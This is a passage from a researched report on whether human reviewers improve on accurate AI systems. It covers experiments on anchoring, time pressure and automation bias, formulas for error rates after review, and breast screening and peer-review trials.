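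For example, a radiologist might put the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an estimate that is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If this evidence is independent of hers, the odds become even and she should say 50%. With the weights from the study, she would say about 30%.

But the AI's answer is based on the same X-ray she read. If it reflects the shadow that already led her to say 20%, it gives her almost no new information, and she should stay near 20% rather than go up to 30%.

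A reviewer can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability for a condition that only 10% of patients have. Taken alone, that is a reason to raise her estimate. But if the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays that look this suspicious to her, 30% is reassuring and she should lower her estimate.

The radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own. A model of their decisions that included this mistake fitted the data much better than models in which they allowed for the overlap between the two, and it was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain AI estimates. They therefore gave the AI too little weight overall, yet it still misled them.

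Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own, but the radiologists gave it less. They also showed little sign of automation bias in the usual sense, since they took about 4% longer with the AI. The AI's influence also seems to have been short-lived. When some radiologists read the same X-rays again at least two weeks later, the AI estimates they had seen earlier no longer influenced them.

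These results are averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The AI was far from highly accurate, so the study can't show how much weight radiologists would give to a system that is right 99% of the time.

Reviewers who give an AI too little weight may still fail to check it carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI was confident.

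### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

The physicians in Gaube's study were about equally accurate whether they thought their advice came from an AI or a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that the source label made a difference for teachers, but only for one kind of error.

Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

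| | Gap when the 5 came from a "colleague" | Gap when the 5 came from an "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 was too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 was too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (22%) when the mark was too harsh, but made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient.

Teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark when the 5 they were shown was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whichever label it carried. They seem to have been reluctant to take marks away from a student, even when the 5 was labelled as the AI's.

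Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept harsh AI marks because harshness makes the AI seem competent. Their evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying those marks.

The effect of telling reviewers that advice comes from an algorithm probably depends on the task. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, palliative care professionals gave more weight to the same kind of advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

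The teacher experiment tests the effect of the label, not of anchoring itself, because every teacher saw a 5. Measuring anchoring would require another group to grade the exercise without seeing a mark. The fair mark was easy to work out from the list, so the remaining gaps could indicate strong anchoring. But some teachers may have disagreed that marks should depend only on the number of correct answers. Several commented that a grade should take into account circumstances such as illness, learning difficulties or family situation.

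## What does time pressure change?

A reviewer with less time gathers less evidence of her own before deciding. If she already leans towards the AI's answer, that lean then has more influence on her decision. Experiments mostly support this when people see the advice before forming a view. But hurried people sometimes follow advice less, and people who follow it more can end up more accurate.

### How a small lean grows

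Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two answers as a random walk. In this description, a marker moves along a line with a boundary at each end, one for accepting the AI's answer and one for rejecting it. Each thing the reviewer notices moves the marker a little towards one end, and she decides when it reaches a boundary. A hurried reviewer sets the boundaries closer together than a careful one does, so she needs less evidence to decide.

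Suppose a case is so unclear that each step is equally likely to go either way. If the marker starts in the middle, she accepts the AI's answer half the time. If seeing the AI's answer moves the starting point towards acceptance, the chance becomes:

chance of accepting = 1/2 + *h*/*a*

Here *h* is the head start and *a* is the distance between the boundaries. With a head start of 0.2, she accepts the AI's answer 60% of the time when the boundaries are 2 apart and 70% of the time when they are 1 apart. She trusts the AI no more than before, but the marker has less room to wander away from where it started. (These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from an experiment.)

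A highly accurate AI probably gives a larger head start, because the reviewer has good reason to expect it to be right. With a head start of 0.5, moving the boundaries from 2 apart to 1 apart raises the chance of accepting from 75% to 100%, because the marker then starts on the accept boundary and she accepts the answer without looking at the case.

Most cases contain some useful evidence, which pulls the marker towards the correct answer. The table again uses a head start of 0.2 and adds this pull.

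| | Boundaries 2 apart | Boundaries 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong: chance that she accepts its answer | 19% | 48% |
| AI is right: chance that she rejects its answer | 7% | 13% |

(The marker drifts towards the correct answer by one unit per unit of time, and its random movement over that time has a standard deviation of one unit.)

In this example, the reviewer is more likely both to accept the AI's errors and to reject its correct outputs when she hurries. If the AI were right on 990 of 1,000 outputs, hurrying would lower her acceptance rate from about 92% to 87%, even though she would accept more than twice as many of the AI's errors. A manager could easily mistake the lower acceptance rate for more careful review.

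Besides giving one answer a head start, advice may trigger a response directly. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a computational model of an air traffic control task to estimate how much people weigh an aid's advice and how much they let it trigger their response. Compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. How people use the advice matters for time pressure because extra seconds can help someone who is still weighing it but not someone who has already responded.

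Time pressure also increases what a reviewer gives up by checking an item. If a clerk has 200 payments waiting, spending two minutes on one invoice leaves her less time for the others. Under the cost-benefit rule described earlier, she should check fewer payments, so some of the extra acceptance under time pressure may be sensible.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues varied the time limit in the tumour cell experiment from the previous section. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. They reviewed 20 images of breast and bowel tissue, first alone and then with the AI, and had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

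The AI was a working program, and its errors were real, not simulated. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so it was far less reliable than the highly accurate systems this report is mainly about.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
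| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the person's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Negative consultations, in which participants switched from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, made up about 7% of judgements with or without the countdown. Participants also made 29 changes from wrong to right. The 7% is a share of all judgements, like the medical figures of 6% to 11% described earlier, so participants followed more than 7% of the AI's wrong advice.

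Time pressure may affect how often people make these mistakes, even though the counts were equal. With only 19 cases in each condition, a real increase from 7% to 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

When negative consultations did happen, the final estimates were about 8 points further from the truth under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They may be right, but they did not test the difference statistically, and it could well be due to chance because errors varied widely within each group of 19 (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points).

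The evidence that the countdown strengthened anchoring is better, though still limited. The weights of 0.41 and 0.48 come from separate models, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference between them. Their other measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. They did test this change, and it would be unlikely if the countdown had no effect.

Participants may have been right to give the AI more weight under the countdown, because their own estimates were less accurate. If the AI's typical error was the same as that of an unhurried participant working alone, the formula in the previous section gives a best weight on the AI of 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it. The shift in the table is close to that size. On average, participants who had the AI's help under the countdown were also more accurate than unhurried participants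 without it.

Participants gave the AI's figure more weight when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate (0.74) than when it was further away (0.30), so they were not following it blindly. This gap probably overstates how well they could tell good advice from bad, because some of the change in their estimates may again come from taking a second look at the image.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants were also more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in cases where they felt more confident with it. Hurried reviewers may therefore feel little doubt when the AI is wrong.

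These findings come from 28 volunteers recruited through a professional network. They judged image patches that came without any clinical background, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Ten seconds may be a fairly mild limit for this task, since pathologists normally estimate tumour cells quickly by eye. A limit too short to see the whole image might have a much larger effect.

Hurrying seemed to reduce the AI's influence in one respect. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025), pathology experts tended to align with the AI more when its wrong figure matched their own wrong estimate, but this tendency appeared weaker under time pressure. Perhaps hurried people pay less attention to whether the AI agrees with them.

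### Advice before or after a first judgement

The random walk suggests that the AI's answer gets the head start only if the reviewer sees it before giving her own. If she answers first, her own answer gets the head start, and time pressure might then make her less likely to change her mind.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders. In the second experiment, 316 online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the conditions had two timers, one for the whole 20-minute session and one that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. People could continue after 60 seconds, but the puzzle timer turned red.

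In the table, "poor" advice means advice that was wrong or inferior. Each cell gives the figure without timers, then the figure with them.

| | Poor advice followed | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 41% / 59% | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% / 44% | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 |
| No AI | – | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 |

Timers made people much more likely to follow poor advice when they saw the advice before answering. When they had to answer first, the increase was smaller and may have been due to chance. Without timers, the order made no clear difference, so testing answer-first review on unhurried staff could underestimate its value for hurried staff. But answering first took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle under time pressure, and it did not clearly improve overall accuracy.

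In Swaroop and colleagues' study, time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without an AI but by only three points for people with one, even though they followed more of the AI's poor advice when rushed. The drop was smaller partly because the study gave half marks for an inferior medicine, so following poor advice did not always lower the score much. An error in a real review queue can do much more harm.

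A luggage screening study also suggests that advice is more useful to hurried people when it comes after they have inspected the image. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid. When it came afterward, the shorter limit worsened performance only for people without an aid.

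Later papers draw opposite conclusions from this study about how much people relied on the aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that hurried people relied on automation less. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes participants agreeing with many incorrect recommendations. Overall performance cannot show which reading is right, because it gets worse both when people reject good advice and when they accept bad advice.

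Most studies set a single time limit for the whole decision, so they can't show which stage was short of time. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time before a person's first answer from the time to revise it. The effect of having less time before the first answer varied by task, but people were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make their final decision. This fits the random-walk model, since people had already committed to an answer and needed time to move away from it.

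The result suggests that in decide-first review, reviewers who record their own answers but then have only a few seconds to consider the AI's may keep their own mistakes. With a highly accurate AI, that could be worse than occasionally following its errors.

The order of events doesn't explain everything. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. For a third of the reviews, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

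Under this time limit, workers were less likely to keep a correct judgement when the AI gave a wrong verdict, so their own answers did not protect them as the random walk would suggest. But workers who saw an explanation with the verdict also became less likely to switch from a wrong judgement to the AI's correct one.

Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried workers relied more heavily on the AI, and one worker reported just going along with it when the clock was running. But careless judgement in general seems a better explanation, because greater reliance should also have made hurried workers more willing to accept correct verdicts, and they were not. In the researchers' statistical models, the type of pressure predicted workers' accuracy but neither measure of how well they used the advice.

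### When deferring in a hurry helps

Whether following an aid more closely does harm depends on how reliable the aid is. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible remedy for people who underuse a reliable aid.

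That remedy could backfire if the aid's rare errors are serious. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs from an AI that gets 990 right.

| | AI errors accepted | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough time | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Hurries and defers more | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Hurries and makes more mistakes of both kinds | 8 | 40 | 48 |

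The reviewer who hurries and defers has the fewest wrong results, because she mostly leaves correct outputs alone. But she lets through twice as many of the AI's errors as the reviewer with enough time. If accepting an AI error does more than about four times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct output, hurrying does more harm overall. This would not show up in a count of correct results or in most experiments, which weight every case equally.

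A similar problem applies to a reassuring-looking result in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Rieger and Manzey asked people to find letters in a simulated medical image, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people who worked alone worse at telling whether a target letter was there, but did not have this effect on people with the aid.

Yet people searched less of the image under time pressure, and they also searched less when they had the aid. Their performance held up because the aid was nearly always right, so their reduced searching rarely mattered. It would matter in exactly the cases where the aid was wrong, and an average over all images gives those cases very little weight. (People with the aid also did worse than the aid would have done alone, whatever the time limit.)

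Overall accuracy can mislead an organisation that tests whether its reviewers can work faster. Suppose it halves the time per case and finds that accuracy stays at 99%. If the AI is 99% accurate, reviewers could get the same result by approving everything. To find out whether they are still checking, the organisation would have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

### How tight is the limit?

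How much pressure a time limit creates depends on the task. Four seconds might be enough to spot a gun in a nearly empty bag, but 12 may be too few to compare several pieces of information about a mission.

In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept an automated system's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. With 12 seconds, they were worse at telling when to accept the advice and found the work more demanding. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants also caught fewer of the system's errors when they had less time.

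Tatasciore and Loft also made the system more transparent by showing users more about how it worked. This helped people use the advice more accurately, but it did not offset the harm of the shorter time limit. Explanations take time to read, so their value depends partly on how much time users have.

A timer sometimes makes people rush more than it requires. The workers who judged hotel reviews took about 30 seconds without a time limit, but only about 20 when they had 30 seconds to earn their bonus. Swaroop's participants who saw the AI's answer first likewise took 41 seconds on average, although the suggested time was 60. Showing reviewers how much time they can take might help, although none of these experiments tested that.

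Extra time helps only if reviewers know enough about the task to use it. Rosbach et al. and Swaroop et al. both describe a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi's group in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Those with more time were better able to move away from the AI's prediction and use their own knowledge. People with relevant knowledge also moved away from the prediction more effectively.

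The hotel review workers had much less to draw on, since people judge such reviews correctly only about 55% of the time. In another part of that experiment, where they lost money for wrong answers, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. A reviewer who checks a fluent summary without access to the file is in much the same position, so giving her another minute may help very little.

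Time pressure may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with either 15 or 4 seconds per decision. After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 73.3 with the longer limit and 70.8 with the shorter one. AI advice lowered the average more, from 75.2 to 69.1.

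These changes are small on a 200-point scale, and a person can feel less responsible without checking less. Salatino and colleagues also reported no effect of time pressure on how often participants chose to attack. Participants could still have followed more wrong advice under time pressure, attacking just as often but making worse choices about when to attack.

### A countdown and a long queue

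Most reviewers have a number of cases to finish by the end of the day and can divide their time among them as they like, rather than working against a countdown on each case. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their countdown may not have captured how pathologists respond to the pressure of a daily caseload.

Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 120 outputs. If the software allows 30 seconds for each, she can never make a check that takes two minutes. If she only has to finish all 120 within the hour, she can spend 20 seconds on each of 110 outputs and 140 seconds on each of the other ten. A deadline for the whole queue can therefore do less harm than a time limit on each output, even when the average time per output is the same.

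Taking a longer look at ten outputs works only if the reviewer can tell which ones need it. She might choose the ten with the highest stakes, which would be sensible if she could not see where the errors were. But if she chooses the ten that look odd, she will miss an error that looks ordinary. If she chooses at random, she has only about a one in 12 chance of including the single wrong output in the queue.

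A queue also penalizes careful work, because a reviewer who spends two extra minutes on one case has less time for the rest or finishes late. With a countdown for each case, she can use all 30 seconds on one and still have 30 seconds for the next. Workplace quotas can add to the queue's penalty.

The experiments also used short sessions. Swaroop's participants worked for 20 minutes, and Haduong and Smith's study took about half an hour. Such short sessions provide little evidence about a reviewer in the seventh hour of a shift, who may be tired as well as hurried.

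The effects of a busy period may outlast it. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between timed and untimed. The timers did not clearly make people follow more poor advice, even when they saw the AI's answer first. But people who had already worked with timers kept working at about the same speed once the timers were gone, so the later untimed blocks were not a fair measure of unhurried work. If reviewers behave similarly, those who learn to approve outputs quickly during a backlog may keep doing so after it clears.

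## Does human review improve on an accurate AI alone?

A reviewer who misses most of an AI's errors can still improve on the AI alone if she rarely changes its correct outputs to incorrect ones. Improving on the AI becomes harder as it gets more accurate, because she has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs that she could make wrong.

### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* her wrong override rate. A result can be wrong after review because she missed an AI error, which happens on a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs, or because she spoiled a correct output, which happens on a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding the two gives:

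error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if she fixes more than she adds:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

(This assumes that she puts the right answer in place of every error she catches.)

Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors. In 1,000 outputs, she fixes three of the ten errors, so the results are worse than the AI's alone if she spoils more than three of the 990 correct outputs. Her review improves on the AI only if she wrongly overrides less than about 0.3% of its correct outputs. The table shows this limit for other cases.

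| AI's error rate | Highest useful *f* if she catches 80% of errors | Highest useful *f* if she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

These limits are strict. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study rejected 16% of correct recommendations, about 50 times the 0.3% limit, though they would probably have rejected fewer from an AI that was nearly always right.

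### A better AI with a less attentive reviewer

Suppose a company replaces an AI that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of errors instead of 80%. If she never makes a correct output wrong, the share of wrong results still falls from 1.0% (5% × 0.2) to 0.7% (1% × 0.7). If she caught no errors, 1.0% of results would be wrong, the same as before the change.

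A smaller improvement in the AI might not make up for the reviewer's lost attention. If the new AI were wrong 2% of the time, 1.4% of results would still be wrong after her review. Something like this may have happened to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who made less accurate assessments with the better AI.

The company also needs to know whether the reviewer still reduces errors. Suppose that, with either AI, she changes 1% of correct outputs to incorrect ones. Switching to the AI with a 1% error rate then lowers the error rate after review from 1.95% to 1.69%. The switch is worthwhile, but the error rate would be only 1% if the company used that AI without her review.

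### When some errors are worse than others

A reviewer who adds more errors than she fixes can still reduce total harm. If she catches 30% of the errors of a 99% accurate AI and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, she fixes three errors in 1,000 outputs and adds about ten. Her review reduces total harm if the errors she fixes are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the errors she adds.

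The AI's own errors also differ in severity. Suppose both of the company's AIs make two severe errors in every 1,000 outputs, because the developers of the new one removed only minor errors. If the reviewer catches severe and minor errors at the same rate, the results are:

| | Old AI, 80% caught | New AI, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|
| All errors let through, per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 7 |
| Severe errors let through, per 1,000 outputs | 0.4 | 1.4 |

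The new arrangement produces fewer errors overall but more than three times as many severe ones. To account for this, the company could replace *d* with the share of total harm that her corrections prevent. This share is difficult to measure because severe errors may be too rare for the company to estimate how many she catches.

### People with AI against AI alone

Many studies compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. To find out whether the person improves on the AI, researchers also have to test the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

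On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this split with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

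| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why people improved on the AI's accuracy when identifying birds but lowered it when judging hotel reviews.

A person who reviews a 99% accurate AI will usually be less accurate than the AI, so these results suggest that her review is likely to lower accuracy on average. However, most of the AIs in these experiments were far less accurate than that, and the results varied widely between experiments. The analysis also compares average performance, so it would not show whether reviewers prevented a few especially harmful errors.

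Newer AI does not seem to have changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so mistakes in the data could have affected these figures.

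### Could people take over when the AI is unsure?

An organisation could send people only the cases that are hard for the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with more than 420 online participants and the language model GPT-5-mini. The tasks included answering factual questions, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

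The best rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the participants', based on how confident each was, raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%. The study was far too small to establish a gain of that size. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect choices would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

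Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. On 122 of these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, less than one question behind. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They mostly adopted the AI's correct answers and did not get much better at catching its errors.

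But people knew some things that the AI didn't. Someone who always knew whether to use the AI's answer or the participants' unaided answer would have scored 53.3% on these questions. The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions required expert knowledge, so specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors.

### What the breast screening trials compared

AI support has done well in real breast screening. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

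*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with counts from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next routine one.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
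| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, but does not establish that it was better.

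The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next scan. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

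MASAI does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone. It supports using AI with fewer human readings. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Gommers as saying that the results did not support replacing staff with AI but might justify using it to ease their workload. Most of the radiologists were experienced, so a less skilled group might not do as well.

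Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided anchoring by hiding the AI's results from the two radiologists. Scans that the AI scored high enough went to a meeting where radiologists decided jointly, even if neither reader had picked them out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. Because the AI was checking the radiologists' readings, the trial does not show how well people review an AI's output.

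### Planted flaws in medical papers

AI may now be much better than people at some kinds of checking. The Polish website Geekweek describes a 2026 preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 language models clinical trial papers with deliberate flaws in their methods. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the flaws, and the worst found more than half. Human reviewers had found 27% in a 2008 study that the preprint builds on.

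The human figure probably understates what people can do. The 607 reviewers in the 2008 study did not know that the papers contained planted flaws. Nobody had asked them to list every flaw, so a reviewer who found one good reason to reject a paper could stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop looking. Some of today's standards for clinical trials were also not yet widely used in 2008.

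The models raised objections in 14% to 29% of cases where the team had planted no flaw. Some of these objections may have been justified, since published papers also contain mistakes. But if most were false alarms, an editor who acted on all of them would reject many sound papers.

Neither study tested whether a person can improve on the AI's review. Testing this would require measuring how many of the AI's misses a person catches. If a set of papers contained 100 flaws and the AI found 96, a person who found 27% of flaws at random would catch about one of the remaining four. She might catch none if she and the AI found the same flaws hard to see, or all four if finding them required her knowledge of the field.

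### Could a less accurate AI be better?

If people make less effort when an AI improves, an employer might do better with a weaker AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) used an economic model to work out when this would happen.

In the basic model, an employer wants to choose the best of several projects. The AI identifies it with probability *q* and otherwise makes no recommendation. A worker can also find a good project, but only by making an effort, which she would rather avoid. If the AI has the final say, the employer uses her project only when the AI has found nothing. A better AI makes her project less likely to be used, so she makes less effort.

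In one version of the model, her chance of finding a project is 1 − *q*. Suppose the project she prefers is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best one. The employer's average payoff, as a share of the best possible, is then:

*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)²

| How often the AI finds the best project | Employer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 80% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 99% | 99% |

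An AI that succeeds 40% of the time leaves the employer worse off than no AI, because the employer loses more from the worker's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. The employer benefits only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. The worker tries harder if she has the final say, so an employer who needs her effort may prefer to let her decide.

This is a weak argument for making a highly accurate AI less accurate, because in this example every improvement beyond 37.5% raises the employer's payoff. Athey and colleagues also conclude that a perfect AI should decide alone. Other assumptions about the cost of effort would change these numbers.

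The basic model also differs from ordinary review in that its AI never gives a wrong answer, so the worker fills gaps and has no errors to catch. In a failure, the employer loses only the value of a good project. If an AI could approve a fatal dose of a drug, losing a reviewer's attention might matter even if the AI were 99% accurate.

### Reasons to keep a reviewer

A reviewer can improve on a more accurate AI if she has information that the AI lacks. Athey and colleagues give the examples of a driver who understands an unusual layout around roadworks and a hiring manager who notices qualities that are not on an applicant's CV. A doctor may likewise know that a patient cannot take a drug when the reason is missing from the file. The reviewer loses this advantage if she has only the information that the AI was given.

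A person can also explain a decision, hear an appeal and take responsibility for a mistake. These are good reasons to have someone in charge, but they don't necessarily require her to check every output. A manager can answer for an AI system and investigate complaints about it, as she does for a department.

Unfamiliar failures are a stronger reason to keep checking. An AI's error rate can jump when a hospital buys a new scanner or a supplier changes its invoices. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors and spoils 0.5% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she raises the error rate to about 1.2%. If a fault makes the AI wrong 20% of the time, she lowers it to 14.4%. Over a year, she prevents more errors than she adds if the fault is present more than about 3.4% of the time, or roughly one day in 30.

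This calculation assumes that she catches the same share of errors on the bad days. She might catch more if the errors are common and strange, or fewer if she has stopped looking. She could also report the fault so that someone fixes it, which may be worth far more than correcting individual errors.

### Removing or redirecting the reviewer

If a reviewer causes more harm than she prevents, the organisation would do better to use the AI's output without her review. Even if she prevents slightly more harm than she causes, she may be more useful doing other work.

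A reviewer could check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and software can pick out 100 outputs that contain five of them. The error rate in that group is 5%, so a reviewer who catches 30% of errors can wrongly change up to 1.6% of the correct outputs before she introduces more errors than she corrects, compared with 0.3% if she reviewed everything. But nobody then checks the other 900 outputs, which contain the remaining five errors. Xu's results suggest that an AI's confidence may be a poor way to choose the group.

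People can also gather new evidence. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, an AI scored the mammograms of women whom radiologists had already cleared, and the researchers invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to join. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that they randomly assigned those who agreed to have an MRI or not. MRI finds more cancers but costs too much to offer to everyone. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the women who had the MRI as among those who did not. Rereading the mammograms would probably have achieved much less, because the radiologists had already found nothing on them.

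Academic journals could redirect people in a different way. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* describes a preprint by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, who compared human and AI reviews of draft papers. Three former journal editors preferred the AI's review in 87% of comparisons, but they saw only ten randomly chosen pairs and judged the quality of the reviews, not the number of errors each one caught.

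King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. An editor would instead read the paper, the AI's review and the author's reply. The author has a strong incentive to point out the AI's errors, but only where its review is too harsh. If the AI misses a serious flaw, the editor may be the only person left to notice it.

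## Does required human review work in practice?

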